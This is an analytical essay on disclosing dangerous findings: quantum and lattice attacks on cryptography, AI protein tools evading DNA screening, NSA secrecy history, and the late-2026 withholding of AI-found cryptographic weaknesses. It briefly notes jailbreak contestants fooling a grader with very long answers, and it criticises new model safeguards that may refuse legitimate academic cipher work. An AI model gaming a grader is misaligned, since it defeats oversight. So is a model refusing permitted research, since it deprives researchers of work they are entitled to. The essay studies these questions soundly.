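In March 2026, Google's quantum computing team used a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had found a new attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects most cryptocurrencies and much web traffic. A large enough quantum computer could break this cryptography with a method that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994, but no such machine exists yet. How soon one might exist depends partly on how large it has to be.

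In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than half a million physical qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits of memory) could find a private key in about nine minutes, after some preparatory work. That is nearly 20 times fewer qubits than earlier estimates.

The team had previously published its methods in full, but this time it withheld the circuits, the exact sequences of operations, because it thought attackers might use them. It still wanted to publish the estimate because people who overestimate how hard an attack would be may put off replacing their cryptography. But an estimate without evidence might look like an attempt to scare cryptocurrency owners, and a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence. Babbush and Neven (2026) add in *Safeguarding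 cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google consulted the US government, and they urge other teams to publish in the same way.

The proof covers one step of the attack, the addition of two points on the curve, which accounts for most of the resources the attack needs. Google wrote a program that takes a secret circuit, simulates it on 9,024 test inputs, checks the answers and counts the resources used. It also published a hash of the circuit, which commits the team to that circuit. The program generates the test inputs from the circuit, so the team couldn't choose easy ones. If a circuit gave wrong answers for more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 2⁻¹³⁰. An error rate below 1% is acceptable because Shor's method would still usually work.

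Readers can calculate from there how many Toffoli gates the whole attack needs. These are the operations that largely determine how long a quantum program takes. The smaller circuit uses at most 2.7 million of them. Each addition also needs about 200,000 gates to look up stored values, and the attack needs 28 additions. That makes about 81 million gates, within the 90 million that Google stated. The proof doesn't cover the half a million physical qubits or the nine minutes. Those figures depend on assumptions about the speed and error rates of future hardware, which readers have to judge.

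In April, Trail of Bits, a security company, produced a proof of a circuit better than Google's. The proof passed Google's checks, but the circuit could never run on a quantum computer. The company had found two mistakes in Google's program. The program did not check that every operation in the secret circuit had a valid code number, so Trail of Bits could use an invalid number to make it carry out a Toffoli operation without counting it. The program also let a circuit use the same qubit as both input and output, which allowed operations that quantum physics forbids.

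Google corrected the program, and its estimate didn't change. But the forgery shows that a proof of this kind establishes only that a certain program accepted a secret input. Someone still has to check that the program tests the right thing. Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. Trail of Bits could find the mistakes only because Google had published the program with clear documentation, while keeping the circuit secret.

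The circuits themselves stayed secret for about two months. On 1 June the French researcher André Schrottenloher published his own circuits in full. The figures below come from Trail of Bits and Ivezic (2026), *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*.

| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
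| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Trail of Bits' forgery | 1,164 | 0 |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who had found the improvement, wasn't surprised. He explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) that the main idea was already in his team's earlier paper on a different quantum algorithm, and that Schrottenloher had made the connection. After colleagues questioned whether publishing was wise, Gidney had agreed to the proof, partly because he liked the technique. He now thinks that "we should just publish openly".

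Gidney gives three reasons not to announce a secret solution, none of which depends on the earlier paper. An announcement attracts people to the problem, and quantum computing is such a small field that the number working on it could grow a hundredfold. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find, which Bostrom calls an idea hazard. Finally, criminals and governments learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the details.

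The case counts against using zero-knowledge proofs this way, but it was an unusually hard test. The secret had to last until vulnerable systems switched to new cryptography, which will take years. Two months of secrecy protected nobody because no existing computer could run the circuits. A proof might work better for an ordinary software flaw with a 30-day embargo, where it could show customers that they need to prepare for an urgent update without telling them where the flaw is. Trail of Bits cautions that this would not replace publishing the details later, since defenders and other researchers need them.

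Jailbreaks are harder to prove. A finder would have to show that he has a prompt that makes a particular model give an answer a grader counts as harmful. Proving every step of that process would take an enormous amount of computation for a large model. If the model is closed, only its developer has the weights needed to generate the proof. Even then, the proof would show only that the grader had counted the answer as harmful. Contestants in Anthropic's first test fooled the grader with very long answers, and a valid proof could hide the same trick because nobody would be able to read the answer.

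### The lattice papers

Anthropic relied on outside reviewers to check its lattice results in November 2026. An unreleased Claude model had found a quantum attack on structured lattices, which underlie the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. Some of the reviewers belonged to what became the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG).

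Anthropic first planned to publish on Wednesday 25 November, then that Friday because of Thanksgiving, and finally on Monday the 30th, according to Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, a co-author of Google's paper. His account is reported in Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), an AI-written summary of another outlet's report. Drake thought too many people had seen the drafts, and that they should have discussed them on an encrypted service such as Signal instead of Slack. He attributed the leaks to carelessness.

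Rumours spread in the meantime. On 26 November *Nature* published an article about a possible breakthrough, and two days later *The Guardian* reported talk of important cryptographic findings at AI companies. Some people online thought somebody had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would have broken RSA, a widely used form of encryption. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase told customers it knew of no immediate threat.

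CIRG's website appeared during this. On its home page, the group named 21 cryptographers from universities and companies, said they advised on how to disclose a break, and listed one statement as "forthcoming". Steve Weis, a security researcher at Anthropic, drew attention to the site on social media, then had to explain that CIRG was independent of Anthropic and that he hadn't meant his post as a hint. In *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, Otto (2026) noted that the group had not said how it chose incidents, how it would publish its findings or whether it had any formal authority.

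Anthropic's four papers and CIRG's assessment came out late on 30 November. The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time. If n is the size of each structured component of the lattice, and the number of components stays fixed, the running time grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n. Earlier attacks took exponential time, so doubling n roughly doubled the bits of security. Under the new attack, doubling n from 256 to 512 increases the bits of security by only about a quarter, from 8 × 8 to 9 × 9 times some constant.

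But the constant is so large that the attack is useless at the sizes people use. CIRG estimated, with help from AI models, that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the standards. The standards gain strength by adding components while n stays at 256, so the result doesn't apply directly to how they scale. The group expected others to improve the attack and said the open question was whether the improvements would make real systems easier to break.

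The group advised organisations to keep replacing their old cryptography, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. It recommended that they choose the highest security level their applications can support and ideally combine schemes based on different mathematics. It also asked AI companies to tell cryptographers what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break and how much effort they had spent on each.

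That last request concerns negative results, which readers couldn't check from the papers. Anthropic said that it had found no better attack on unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may be safer, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. CIRG treated this as meaningful evidence in favour of unstructured lattices. Anyone with the paper can check an attack, but a failure to find one is only as informative as the search behind it, and readers can't repeat a search by a model that the company hasn't released.

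### Why the review group's launch caused alarm

In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) points out the irony that a group formed to give measured advice fuelled the speculation. People saw respected cryptographers organising and assumed they were responding to a catastrophe. Knodel thinks commentators should have waited for the statement.

Waiting is easier to recommend in hindsight. Readers at the time knew that experts had set up an incident group and had something to say, but not what. AI had been solving famous mathematical problems so quickly that autumn that readers could reasonably think the news might be bad. The launch was one of Bostrom's signaling hazards because it revealed something about what the founders knew.

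The group could have said straight away that it knew of no practical break in the new standards. That would probably have helped, but if a group denies every harmless rumour, people will take a later refusal to comment as confirmation. The group could avoid this by never commenting before publication, even when the news is good.

A simpler precaution is to set up such a group during a quiet period, with published rules and regularly scheduled reviews. Outsiders would then learn very little from its meetings. CIRG's founders didn't have that option in November, but they could at least have launched the website on the same day as the statement. According to Basis Desk, they now plan to turn the group into a permanent body, ideally an independent non-profit.

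The review went well despite the rumours. Cryptographers had two weeks to work out what the attack meant for real systems, which is a separate task from checking the mathematics. Their assessment came out with the papers, so specialists who distrusted the group could check its conclusions.

### The Paraphrase Project

Tiered access lets more people check a finding without opening it to everyone. The best-known example is the Paraphrase Project, led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft. Wittmann and colleagues suspected that AI protein-design tools could change a toxin's sequence enough to evade DNA companies' screening software while preserving the shape that makes it work.

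Working entirely on computers, the researchers used openly available tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern. They ran the variants through several screening programs, some of which missed many of them. As security researchers would with a software flaw, they told the makers of the programs privately, helped them develop a patch and waited until it was in use before publishing the results in *Science* in October 2025. The patched programs caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

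The comparison with software isn't perfect. The patch does nothing if a DNA company doesn't screen its orders. Even with the patch, about 3% of the most worrying variants still got through, so the team was describing a vulnerability it had only partly fixed. Nobody knows how many of the variants would have been toxic, because the researchers didn't make any of them.

The team left the most sensitive data and code out of the paper and gave them to IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit in Geneva. Applicants have to say who they are and why they want the material, and specialists review each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that limits how they may use the material. The team sorted it by hazard, so that someone who needs only the less dangerous part doesn't receive the rest. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system, and the arrangement allows material to be released later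 if it stops being dangerous.

An important advantage of this over a panel of reviewers is that the authors don't choose who examines their work, so a sceptic with a good reason can apply. IBBIS isn't completely separate from the authors, since a member of its staff was one of them. The vetting also has to work every time, because IBBIS can't recover the data once an applicant has shared it. Strict vetting may exclude capable researchers at little-known institutions, who are sometimes the ones to find a mistake.

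### What would suit an uplift trial

A trial of whether a model helps novices is harder to verify than a quantum circuit, because nobody can run it again on a computer. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the published success rates follow from a set of secret records, but a researcher who invented all the records could produce an equally valid proof. Readers also rarely doubt the arithmetic. In the Active Site study, they can divide four successes by 77 participants themselves. They would be more likely to ask whether the staff had assigned people to the groups at random, whether anyone in the internet-only group had used a chatbot at home, and whether the assessors really didn't know who was in which group.

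Commitments would help more, especially before the trial starts. Active Site could register its study openly. But if part of a plan is too sensitive to publish, such as a scoring guide for pathogen work, the researchers could publish a commitment to that part and later open it only to reviewers. They could also commit to the random list that assigns participants to groups, so that nobody could quietly move a talented participant from one group to the other. The trial's existence would have to be public, because otherwise a company could leave an embarrassing commitment unopened.

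When the trial ends, the researchers could make a separate commitment for each participant's file. A reviewer would then choose some files at random, which the researchers would have to open. Suppose there are 153 files, as there would have been for Active Site, and someone has falsified 15. A reviewer who checks 20 has about an 11% chance of missing all 15, and one who checks 40 has less than a 1% chance. The commitments only prevent the researchers from changing a file after the reviewer has asked for it. To find out whether the file was accurate to begin with, the reviewer would need to compare it with laboratory records and talk to the participant.

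Reviewers of an uplift trial would therefore have to start much earlier than CIRG did. Cryptographers could assess the lattice attack from drafts because the drafts contained everything they needed. To check whether novices received hints from staff, reviewers would have to visit the laboratory while the novices were working, preferably unannounced. The researchers would need to agree to this before anyone knew the results, and to let the reviewers say publicly if the company later withheld those results.

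Tiered access suits the remaining material, such as the conversations that SecureBio and RAND reanalysed. A custodian like IBBIS could hold these records and let other vetted teams check both the trial and the reanalysis for mistakes. Researchers who want to share records this way have to ask participants at the start for permission to show their conversations to outsiders, because tracing 153 people later would be slow and some would refuse.

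## Findings held back by governments and laboratories

Google's quantum team and the Paraphrase Project's researchers decided for themselves what to withhold. Governments have also tried to make that decision for researchers, in cryptography since the 1970s. University cryptographers won their freedom to publish in a series of disputes with the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American secrets. The agency has published very little of what it knows.

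### What IBM and NSA knew about DES

In the early 1970s a banking customer asked IBM to encrypt the messages between cash machines and a central computer. IBM's team designed DES in response, with technical advice from NSA. The government published the full algorithm when it became the American standard in 1977. But nobody would explain how the designers had chosen the entries in the S-boxes, eight tables that each turn six bits into four, so some people thought they contained a trap door. NSA had wanted a 48-bit key but settled for 56 bits. In 1978 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* summarised a classified inquiry into NSA's role and called on Congress to clarify the government's part in public cryptology.

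Coppersmith, one of the designers of the Data Encryption Standard, explained how its S-boxes were chosen 17 years after the standard came out. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994) wrote that IBM's team knew by 1974 of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. The team kept quiet after discussions with NSA, because publishing the design rules would have revealed the attack and reduced the United States' lead over other countries.

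The attacker starts with two messages that differ in a way he has chosen. DES mixes the key into a message with an operation called XOR, written ⊕, which gives 0 if two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. If a and b are matching parts of the two messages and k is the part of the key mixed into them, then

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference between the two inputs to an S-box without knowing the key. He can't be sure of the difference between the outputs, but some differences are much more likely than others. For one input difference in the first S-box, eight of the 32 possible pairs of inputs give the same output difference. An even spread would give two pairs for each output difference. The attacker works out a likely chain of differences through the rounds, has many pairs of messages encrypted, and looks for pairs whose results differ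 in the way that chain would produce. He can then use those pairs to work out parts of the key.

IBM's rules made every such chain improbable. The best one for an attacker has about a 1 in 234 chance of surviving each pair of rounds. It has to survive 12 of the 16 rounds, so its overall chance is (1/234)⁶, or about 1 in 2⁴⁷. The attacker therefore needs the machine that holds the key to encrypt more than 10¹⁴ messages of his choosing, which is over a million gigabytes of data. The attack counts as a break because that is fewer than the 2⁵⁶ keys he would have to try by brute force, but Coppersmith reasonably called it infeasible.

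Outsiders began to find the method in 1988, when Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. At a meeting in 1989 Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 in another attack on FEAL. Biham and Shamir then reported in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990) that they could break an eight-round DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, and versions with up to 15 rounds faster than by brute force.

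The secret lasted about 15 years. It did little harm to users of DES, because the designers had built in a defence against the attack. NTT's designers had no published account of the attack to guide them, and their cipher was much weaker. Secrecy also left the rumours of a trap door unanswered for years. IBM's team did not foresee linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui developed shortly before Coppersmith wrote. It needs about a tenth as much text as the secret attack and works with any messages the attacker can get. Coppersmith recalled that the team's criteria did not include the rule that would have helped most against it. A larger community might have found that gap sooner, though nobody can know.

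### Secrecy orders

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people to agree on a key over a line that anyone could tap. The NSA regarded the technique as classified, although it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had developed it without access to secret material. Its British counterpart, GCHQ, had discovered much the same technique a few years earlier but didn't reveal this until 1997.

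In July 1977 the IEEE, an engineers' association, received a letter warning that papers on cryptography at its next symposium might violate arms export law. The writer gave only his home address, but he worked for the NSA. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, recounts that the symposium went ahead and the government did nothing. Professors presented some of their students' papers to make sure their universities would back them legally. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress the work, and a Senate committee found that the employee had acted on his own.

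The government did act officially against two inventions. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, to keep his encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reason, no end date and no way to appeal. Carl Nicolai and his partners received a similar order for their "phasorphone", a voice scrambler for telephones and CB radios that cost about $100. According to Time magazine, NSA had offered the inventors research contracts and then consultancies, and they had refused both.

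Schneier (2021), in *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*, quotes an internal NSA history in which neither the research directorate nor the one that protected American communications wanted to classify the scrambler. One official wrote that it was "too late to try to close the door" because so many similar systems were already public, but the operations directorate disagreed. After public protests, the Patent Office withdrew the order against Davida in June and the one against the scrambler in October.

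### Voluntary review before publication

NSA also tried to influence research through funding. In 1980 Inman wrote to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much American university research, about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA. NSA thought that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and invited both men to apply to NSA for funding instead. NSF gave Adleman his grant anyway, but required him to submit any result that might need classifying and wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing it. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to this condition and negotiated different wording before Rivest received a grant in September 1981.

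The American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, university administrators and NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because its members, who had no security clearances, could not tell how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 it proposed a trial of voluntary pre-publication review. Authors would send papers to NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee. NSA's director would choose two of the members and the president's science adviser would choose three. Even after an appeal, neither the author nor the journal would have to comply.

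Davida, the only member to dissent, doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to real systems. He also feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

By 1982 NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, settling both cases to the authors' satisfaction. Wallerstein reports that NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper announcing a radical breakthrough might slip through, and that this would become more likely as more people entered the field. The trial could not show whether review would stop such a paper, because an author who expected NSA to object could choose not to send it. Review also depended on few people having copies. In 1989 NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle, but someone gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

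### Export controls in the 1990s

A 1981 study published by NTIA, part of the US Commerce Department, predicted growing conflict between civilian and national security demands on cryptography. Much of that conflict concerned exports. The government classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. The rules also covered technical information. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) notes that officials had applied them to academic research presented at open meetings inside the United States, on the grounds that foreigners might learn of it there.

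Prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann for about three years after his encryption program PGP spread abroad over the internet, and dropped the case in January 1996. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a textbook that contained the source code for several ciphers, but not a floppy disk with the same code. Karn sued and lost in district court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, also sued, after officials told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption method he had invented. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and an appeals panel agreed in May 1999. The full appeals court decided to rehear the case, but in January 2000 the government relaxed its rules and let people publish most encryption source code online after notifying officials. Bernstein therefore never got a final ruling that settled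 the matter nationally.

Because of the export controls, American companies sold foreign customers software with weak 40-bit keys. In 1995, a French researcher found one of these keys in eight days with borrowed computers. Twenty years later, researchers discovered that attackers could still make many browsers and websites fall back on the old, weak export encryption.

The secrecy orders and export rules mostly restricted designs, which would have made other people's messages harder for the NSA to read. In 2026 the government turned its attention to attacks.

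### The warning of December 2026

On 2 December, NSA, the White House cyber office and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint statement, published by NSA, that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptography currently in use". They did not see an immediate and widespread threat. NSA separately told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed the move the same day, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

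The agencies named neither the companies nor the algorithms, so some readers thought they meant the lattice papers that Anthropic had published two days earlier. On 3 December NIST announced that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and would retire the older standards sooner. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the *Financial Times* that the discovery was new and valid. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Whitehouse's agency said the discovery concerned other algorithms in current use.

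In a joint statement on Saturday 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in the underlying mathematics" while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to them, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

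On Sunday 6 December Axios and Reuters reported that the government had gone further in private. VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause such research, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. Two sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused it at NSA's request. The Reuters report, republished by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), also described proposed rules that NSA had sent to the companies. The rules would require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and would give NSA a first look at any significant codebreaking result.

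| Claim | Who has made it |
|---|---|
| AI models found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Anthropic, OpenAI, US agencies and a British official, all on the record |
| The weaknesses pose no immediate threat | The same |
| The companies are withholding their methods | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| The government asked companies to pause research | Unnamed sources, in several news reports |
| Anthropic has been on hold since October and Google stopped in November | Unnamed sources, to Reuters |
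| NSA has proposed clearances and a first look | Two unnamed sources, to Reuters |
| The companies could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power | Axios, without a named source |

Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to its questions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to confirming the arrangement. He said on a podcast that the government was right to decide that it should settle "who sees what when". In the remarks Reuters quoted, he did not mention a pause.

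Anthropic could have been holding back new work since October and still published the lattice papers on 30 November, if those results were already finished. But outsiders cannot check the sequence of events while the companies withhold the dates. The companies could have published a cryptographic commitment to a dated account of the discovery.

### The case for holding the attack back

Everyone who uses the affected algorithm has to switch to another, as users of SHA-1 did, and that takes years. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2030 to replace the key-agreement methods in their most important systems, until 2031 to replace those systems' signatures, and until 2035 to finish (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Manufacturers build some encryption into equipment for its whole working life, so organisations would have to replace that hardware (Sabin,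 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which can move much faster than most organisations, expect to need until the first half of 2027.

Publishing the method before then would give it to every government and criminal group with enough computing power. The attack might work on millions of systems, whereas a flaw in one company's software exposes only that company's customers. The NSA has warned that adversaries are already recording encrypted messages to read once they can. Delaying publication can't stop the recording, but some of those messages will have lost their value by the time anyone reads them.

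Theft is another reason to limit who knows about a finding. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work. A new attack may fit into a few pages, which are much easier to smuggle out than a model's weights, so the companies have reason to closely limit their own staff's access, whatever they decide about publishing.

### The case against secrecy

Secrecy protects people only until someone else finds the weakness. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, though they have not said whether these were the same ones. Another Reuters source mentioned estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones.

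The benefit of secrecy depends on whether attackers would find the weakness on their own before most users have switched. The companies know better than outsiders how difficult it was to find with their models. By withholding the methods, they have also withheld the best evidence for judging how soon attackers might find it.

Users also find it hard to judge their risk. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that officials have not said whether the danger comes from ordinary computers or quantum ones. A bank might need to replace its signatures this year if an ordinary computer could carry out the attack, but it has more time if the attacker needs a quantum computer. Soghoian fears a rushed upgrade that breaks important systems. The bank would switch to the same post-quantum standards in either case, so it can start without the details, but it can't tell which systems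 to switch first.

Meanwhile, people have been guessing at the secret from the official advice. The NSA told operators of government networks to remove several unapproved algorithms, some of them common on websites and in cryptocurrencies, but did not claim that anyone had broken them. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the list that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers. Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him of a break, in the cryptographers' sense of the word, in one such curve, P-256. Neither claim is confirmed. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes increasingly dire speculation that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from danger. Skilled attackers have probably learned where to look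 from the official hints, which tell ordinary users little.

NSA is also an awkward choice to decide what others may know, because it benefits from unfixed weaknesses. Soghoian asks whether it already knew of these weaknesses and kept them for its own use. There is no public evidence that it did, but its record makes the question fair. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, recalls that NSA secretly influenced Dual_EC_DRBG, a NIST standard for generating keys that NIST later withdrew. Castro also mentions the Clipper chip, a 1993 government design that would have kept copies of users' keys for the authorities. The government abandoned it after Matt Blaze and others publicly criticized it.

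A clearance rule would exclude many of the people best able to check the work. Reuters noted that American AI companies employ experts from around the world, and one of its sources said some foreign cryptographers might be barred from seeing their own results. That would go further than Davida's order, which let him keep his invention.

### Goldwasser's argument

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who helped invent zero-knowledge proofs, separates delaying disclosure from slowing research, which the reported NSA rules combine. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports delaying disclosure when people need time to assess a weakness and protect themselves, but opposes slowing the research. She argues that cryptography is strong because people have attacked it openly for decades, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will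 stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. If legitimate researchers stop, their adversaries can still make similar discoveries, and defenders lose the early warning. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in public confidence in cryptography, though her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

Anthropic and OpenAI cited her the next day to defend their testing. They withheld the methods but argued for continued research, which was much the same position as hers. Their new safeguards are less consistent with that position, because a commercial model may now refuse to help an academic test an old cipher. Foreign laboratories with their own models don't have this limit. The companies could reduce the problem by giving vetted cryptographers access to models without those safeguards.

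A long pause would also leave the new standards less thoroughly tested just as the government is telling everyone to adopt them. Claude's attack on structured lattices showed that models can find things about those standards that specialists had missed. If there is something worse to find, it would be much better to find it before the world finishes switching. This is a strong reason to exempt post-quantum cryptography research from any pause, even if NSA is right to want secrecy about the older algorithms.

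### What carries over to other AI findings

The agencies could issue a useful warning without describing the attack because NIST had already published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. Companies knew what to install even if they knew nothing about the weakness. Few other dangerous AI findings have a remedy already available.

A replacement also means the secrecy can eventually end, whereas details of a biological weapon may have to stay secret indefinitely. Once most systems have switched, the attack will mainly threaten old recorded messages, and publishing it will let cryptographers learn from it. The companies should promise to publish at that point, but they have not.

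Withholding findings may work better in biology, though. Repeating a mathematical discovery takes no materials or laboratory, so anyone with a strong enough model can do it. Someone who works out how to make a pathogen still has to make it, and in the Active Site trial most novices failed at much easier tasks. The cryptographic case is therefore weak evidence that withholding findings is futile in other fields.

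The companies did publish one finding that no replacement can fix: their unreleased models can find weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on. Rivals learned from this that a similar search was likely to succeed. The disclosure also gave everyone else a reason to prepare. Without it, the sudden urgency would have been hard to explain.

Giving an agency a first look would be harder in most other areas of AI. Wallerstein thought the voluntary review of 1981 suited cryptography because only a few dozen people worked in the field, NSA understood their papers, and very few of the papers caused problems. Many thousands of people do AI research, and an agency expert in codes can't judge a virology result. Any such review should at least keep the protections cryptographers obtained in the 1980s: a deadline for the decision, an explanation of any objection, and an appeal to a committee the agency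 did not control.
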